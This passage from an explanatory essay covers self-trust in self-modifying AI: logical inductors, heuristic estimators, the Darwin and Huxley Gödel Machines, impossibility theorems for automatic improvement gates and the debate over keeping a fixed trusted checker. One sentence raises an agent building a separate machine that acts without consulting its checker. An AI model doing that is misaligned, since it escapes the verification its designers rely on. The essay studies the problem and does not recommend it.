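The method also handles sentences such as "on day n, the inductor gives this sentence less than 30%". Its probabilities for these sentences approach 30% as n grows. A trader can't profit from knowing which side of 30% the price is on, because trades have to change smoothly with the price instead of switching at an exact value.

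The self-trust property has nearly the form that the coin example requires. Suppose that on day n the inductor considers a sentence φ and the probability it will give φ on some later day. It expects φ to be true in at least about a fraction p of the cases where that later probability is above p. The cutoff at p again has to be gradual. The property doesn't make any reflection principle provable in T, so it doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem.

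The property holds only in the limit of large n, with no general deadline by which the inductor must be reliable. It also covers only later stages of the same inductor, so a parent that wants to install a different program needs some other reason to trust that program's estimates. Because the property is about beliefs, it does not determine what an agent should do, or what would happen if the agent took an action it is almost certain not to take.

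A controller could use such probabilities to judge the valve program that a proof-based controller has to reject, the one that floods the tank if it finds a contradiction in T. If T is sound, an inductor based on T ends up with a probability for Con(T) strictly between 0 and 1. The controller could start the program if that probability were high enough, but the definition of an inductor doesn't ensure that it will be.

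### Arguments that new arguments can overturn

*Formalizing the presumption of independence*, by Christiano, Neyman and Xu, considers another kind of estimate, made by a program called a heuristic estimator. The program takes a mathematical question and a set of arguments and returns a best guess, which a new argument may change completely.

Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we know of no connection between "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime", we can treat them as independent and estimate that there are about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. The same reasoning predicts just as many pairs x and x + 1 that are both prime. Noticing that one of x and x + 1 must be even reduces that second estimate to a single pair, 2 and 3, while similar considerations change the twin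 prime estimate only moderately.

An estimator would trust itself if a good argument that another argument exists were enough to change its guess. Suppose argument A shows that some argument B exists, and B would make the estimator think X is large. The estimator should then raise its guess for X without seeing B. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that Löb's theorem does not seem to rule this out. The estimator treats the existence of B as a reason to believe that X is large, but it doesn't have to give a high probability to the implication "if such an argument exists, then X is large", which the proof of Löb's theorem needs.

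An estimator of this kind might even find reasons to believe its own axioms are consistent. By default, ZFC would look inconsistent, because it has infinitely many possible proofs and each seems to have some chance of ending in a contradiction. But ZFC can prove that any finite set of its axioms is consistent, and it can also prove that such a proof exists for every finite set. An estimator that accepts the existence of an argument as evidence could conclude that each finite set is almost surely consistent. Because there are only countably many such sets, it could then conclude that, almost surely, all of them are consistent and therefore ZFC is too. It could still revise this conclusion if someone found a contradiction.

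The conjecture is hard to assess because nobody has found an estimator with all the properties that Christiano and his co-authors want. They call this part of their paper speculation and advise most readers to skip it. They also accept that an estimator may remain slightly unsure of its own soundness, and that its estimates for some self-referential sentences may go up and down forever as new arguments arrive. An agent that has to act would need a rule for when to stop considering new arguments. It's also unclear whether an estimator would reject the argument that lets each agent leave the button to the next.

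### Machines that test their changes

Recent systems that modify their own code mostly avoid these questions by testing the changes. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) review such systems in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* and find that practical designs have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a well-known example. It keeps an archive of coding agents, each made of a language model and the program that directs it. The machine repeatedly picks an agent, has it rewrite its own program, tests the result on programming tasks, and adds working versions to the archive. The language model stays the same. In the original experiments, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

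A high-scoring agent doesn't always have high-scoring descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore chooses which agents to develop further by using their descendants' scores to estimate how promising each lineage is. Zhang and colleagues also describe a Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators change along with the agents, but only between fixed periods, so that scores within each period stay comparable.

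None of these machines faces the Löbian obstacle. To approve a copy of itself with one faster subroutine, a machine runs the copy and compares their scores. It doesn't have to prove anything about the copy's reasoning, but the test gives a much weaker guarantee than a proof would.

A passed test is evidence about similar cases. If a new valve program runs 1,000 times on randomly chosen conditions without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate under those conditions is below about 0.3%. The result provides little evidence about conditions that the tests left out. It also can't establish that the tank never overflows, since a test of 1,000 steps can't reveal an overflow at step 5,000. But a single successful run is enough to prove that the button's goal can be met, because that goal requires only that one success exist.

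Selection weakens the evidence further, as it did with the coin. Suppose a machine tests 100 versions on 60 tasks each, and each version can solve half of all tasks. If the results vary independently, the best version will typically score about 66% by luck. A fresh set of tasks would show that this score is too high, unless the machine selects on that set too. Selection doesn't weaken a proof, because if T is sound, its theorems are true however many failed attempts came before the proof was found.

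### What an automatic gate cannot do

*The Self-Improvement Problem* treats tests and proofs in one framework. Its first theorem, described earlier, is that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else.

Moser and colleagues also consider an easier task, in which a searcher receives a list of proposals and only has to return one improvement if the list contains any. The searcher still fails in some cases, even if it can read the code of the program that writes the list. Suppose the present program scores 0 and the list contains a new program followed by endless copies of the present one. The new program runs the searcher on this list and outputs 0 if the searcher picks the new program and 1 otherwise, so it is an improvement exactly when the searcher does not pick it.

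Randomness doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always stops, and gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3. An ordinary program could go through all possible tosses, work out which answer is more likely, and give that one. It would always be right, which the first theorem rules out. If the designer hides the gate's code, an attacker may be unable to write the program that defeats it, but that program still exists. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person's judgement is not a fixed computable procedure.

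The guarantees return if a searcher runs each of a fixed number of proposals for at most T steps (here T is a number, not a theory) and returns the first one that scores better than the present program within that time. The program that contradicts its evaluator is then harmless. It would have to run the whole search inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it would time out and score 0. The proof assistant Lean has checked the two impossibility theorems and this positive result.

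But the positive result concerns the score within the time limit, and a series of improvements in that score can make a program worse. Moser and colleagues construct such a series, shown here for six tasks:

| Version | Correct within the limit | Correct, but too slow | Wrong | Score the gate sees | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
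| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and ruins another slow one. The gate accepts all three updates, and the program ends up solving half as many tasks as at the start. This happens without a hostile proposer or self-reference. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

A gate that accepts only updates proven to be improvements avoids this decline if its theory is sound and the proofs concern the true score. But it also rejects infinitely many real improvements, because a computer can list all the updates the gate accepts but can't list all the real improvements. Recognising a real improvement may require establishing that the present program never produces the right answer, which is a universal condition.

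### Is a fixed, trusted top level enough?

People disagree about how much the Löbian obstacle matters for real systems. One view is that a system can change almost everything about itself as long as a small checker at the top stays the same. On this view, a suggester-verifier agent can replace its suggester without a proof, because the design does not depend on the suggester being reliable. The agent also never has to prove that T is sound, since it never builds an agent with a different checker.

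Amin's proposal for self-modifying programs follows this approach, since "only the mechanical kernel remains trusted". She contrasts it with Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's early-1980s program, whose rules of thumb produced new ones with no such check. Milawa's faster checkers show that a system with a fixed standard can still become faster.

The opposing view is that an agent embedded in the world may eventually have no obvious top level to keep fixed. Fallenstein and Soares expect that a self-improving AI may eventually want a very different architecture, perhaps one spread over many computers, in which no single part plays the role of the agent. The earlier objections to the two-rule agent also apply, since an agent could build a separate machine that acts without consulting the checker.

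The two sides also differ on whether problems with proofs are evidence about reasoners that don't use them. A review released by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, says MIRI believes that whatever obstructs proofs will also obstruct practical robust reasoners. A response printed with the review objects that this "doesn't quite capture" the position. Fallenstein and Soares claim, more cautiously, that many features of their analysis probably have counterparts elsewhere, and cite the return of the procrastination paradox in Christiano's system. This supports their claim, but the evidence is narrow. Reflective oracles grew out of the same system, so they are not an independent second case, and logical induction shows that a computable reasoner can have a useful form of self-trust.

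Some readers also doubt that the paradox matters, because it requires an infinite line of agents. One commenter under *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* found it hard to take seriously because many ways of reasoning fail on infinite problems. Another replied that people see at once that someone has to press the button, so a theory without this conclusion does not capture how people reason. Discounting the future would remove the paradox, but the second commenter wasn't sure that it fits our values, because it implies that a wonderful civilisation that ends after a very long time is almost as good as one that lasts forever. The objection about infinity does not apply to the Löbian obstacle, which can stop a parent from building even its first successor.

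Zhang and colleagues argue that the main limit on present systems is instead self-description. They argue that a program must have an adequate description of itself, and be able to use it, to sustain self-improvement, and they find no evidence that language models have such a description in the full sense. They also cite experiments in which models stopped improving after a few rounds of self-criticism. Several of those experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

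Christiano, Neyman and Xu give a different reason why the obstacle may not be the main problem for agents that need proofs. Let f be a complicated function that outputs 0 or 1 for each number with no apparent pattern, and consider the claim that at every point after the first 100 terms, more than 1% of the outputs so far are 1s. This is almost certainly true if f has no hidden structure, but without such structure there may be nothing to base a proof on. They suspect that unprovable truths of this ordinary kind are far more common than sentences like Con(T). Suppose a drain opens whenever f outputs 1, and the tank stays safe as long as this happens often enough. The controller would have to refuse this arrangement even if it could trust every proof in T, because T would probably contain no proof that the tank is safe.
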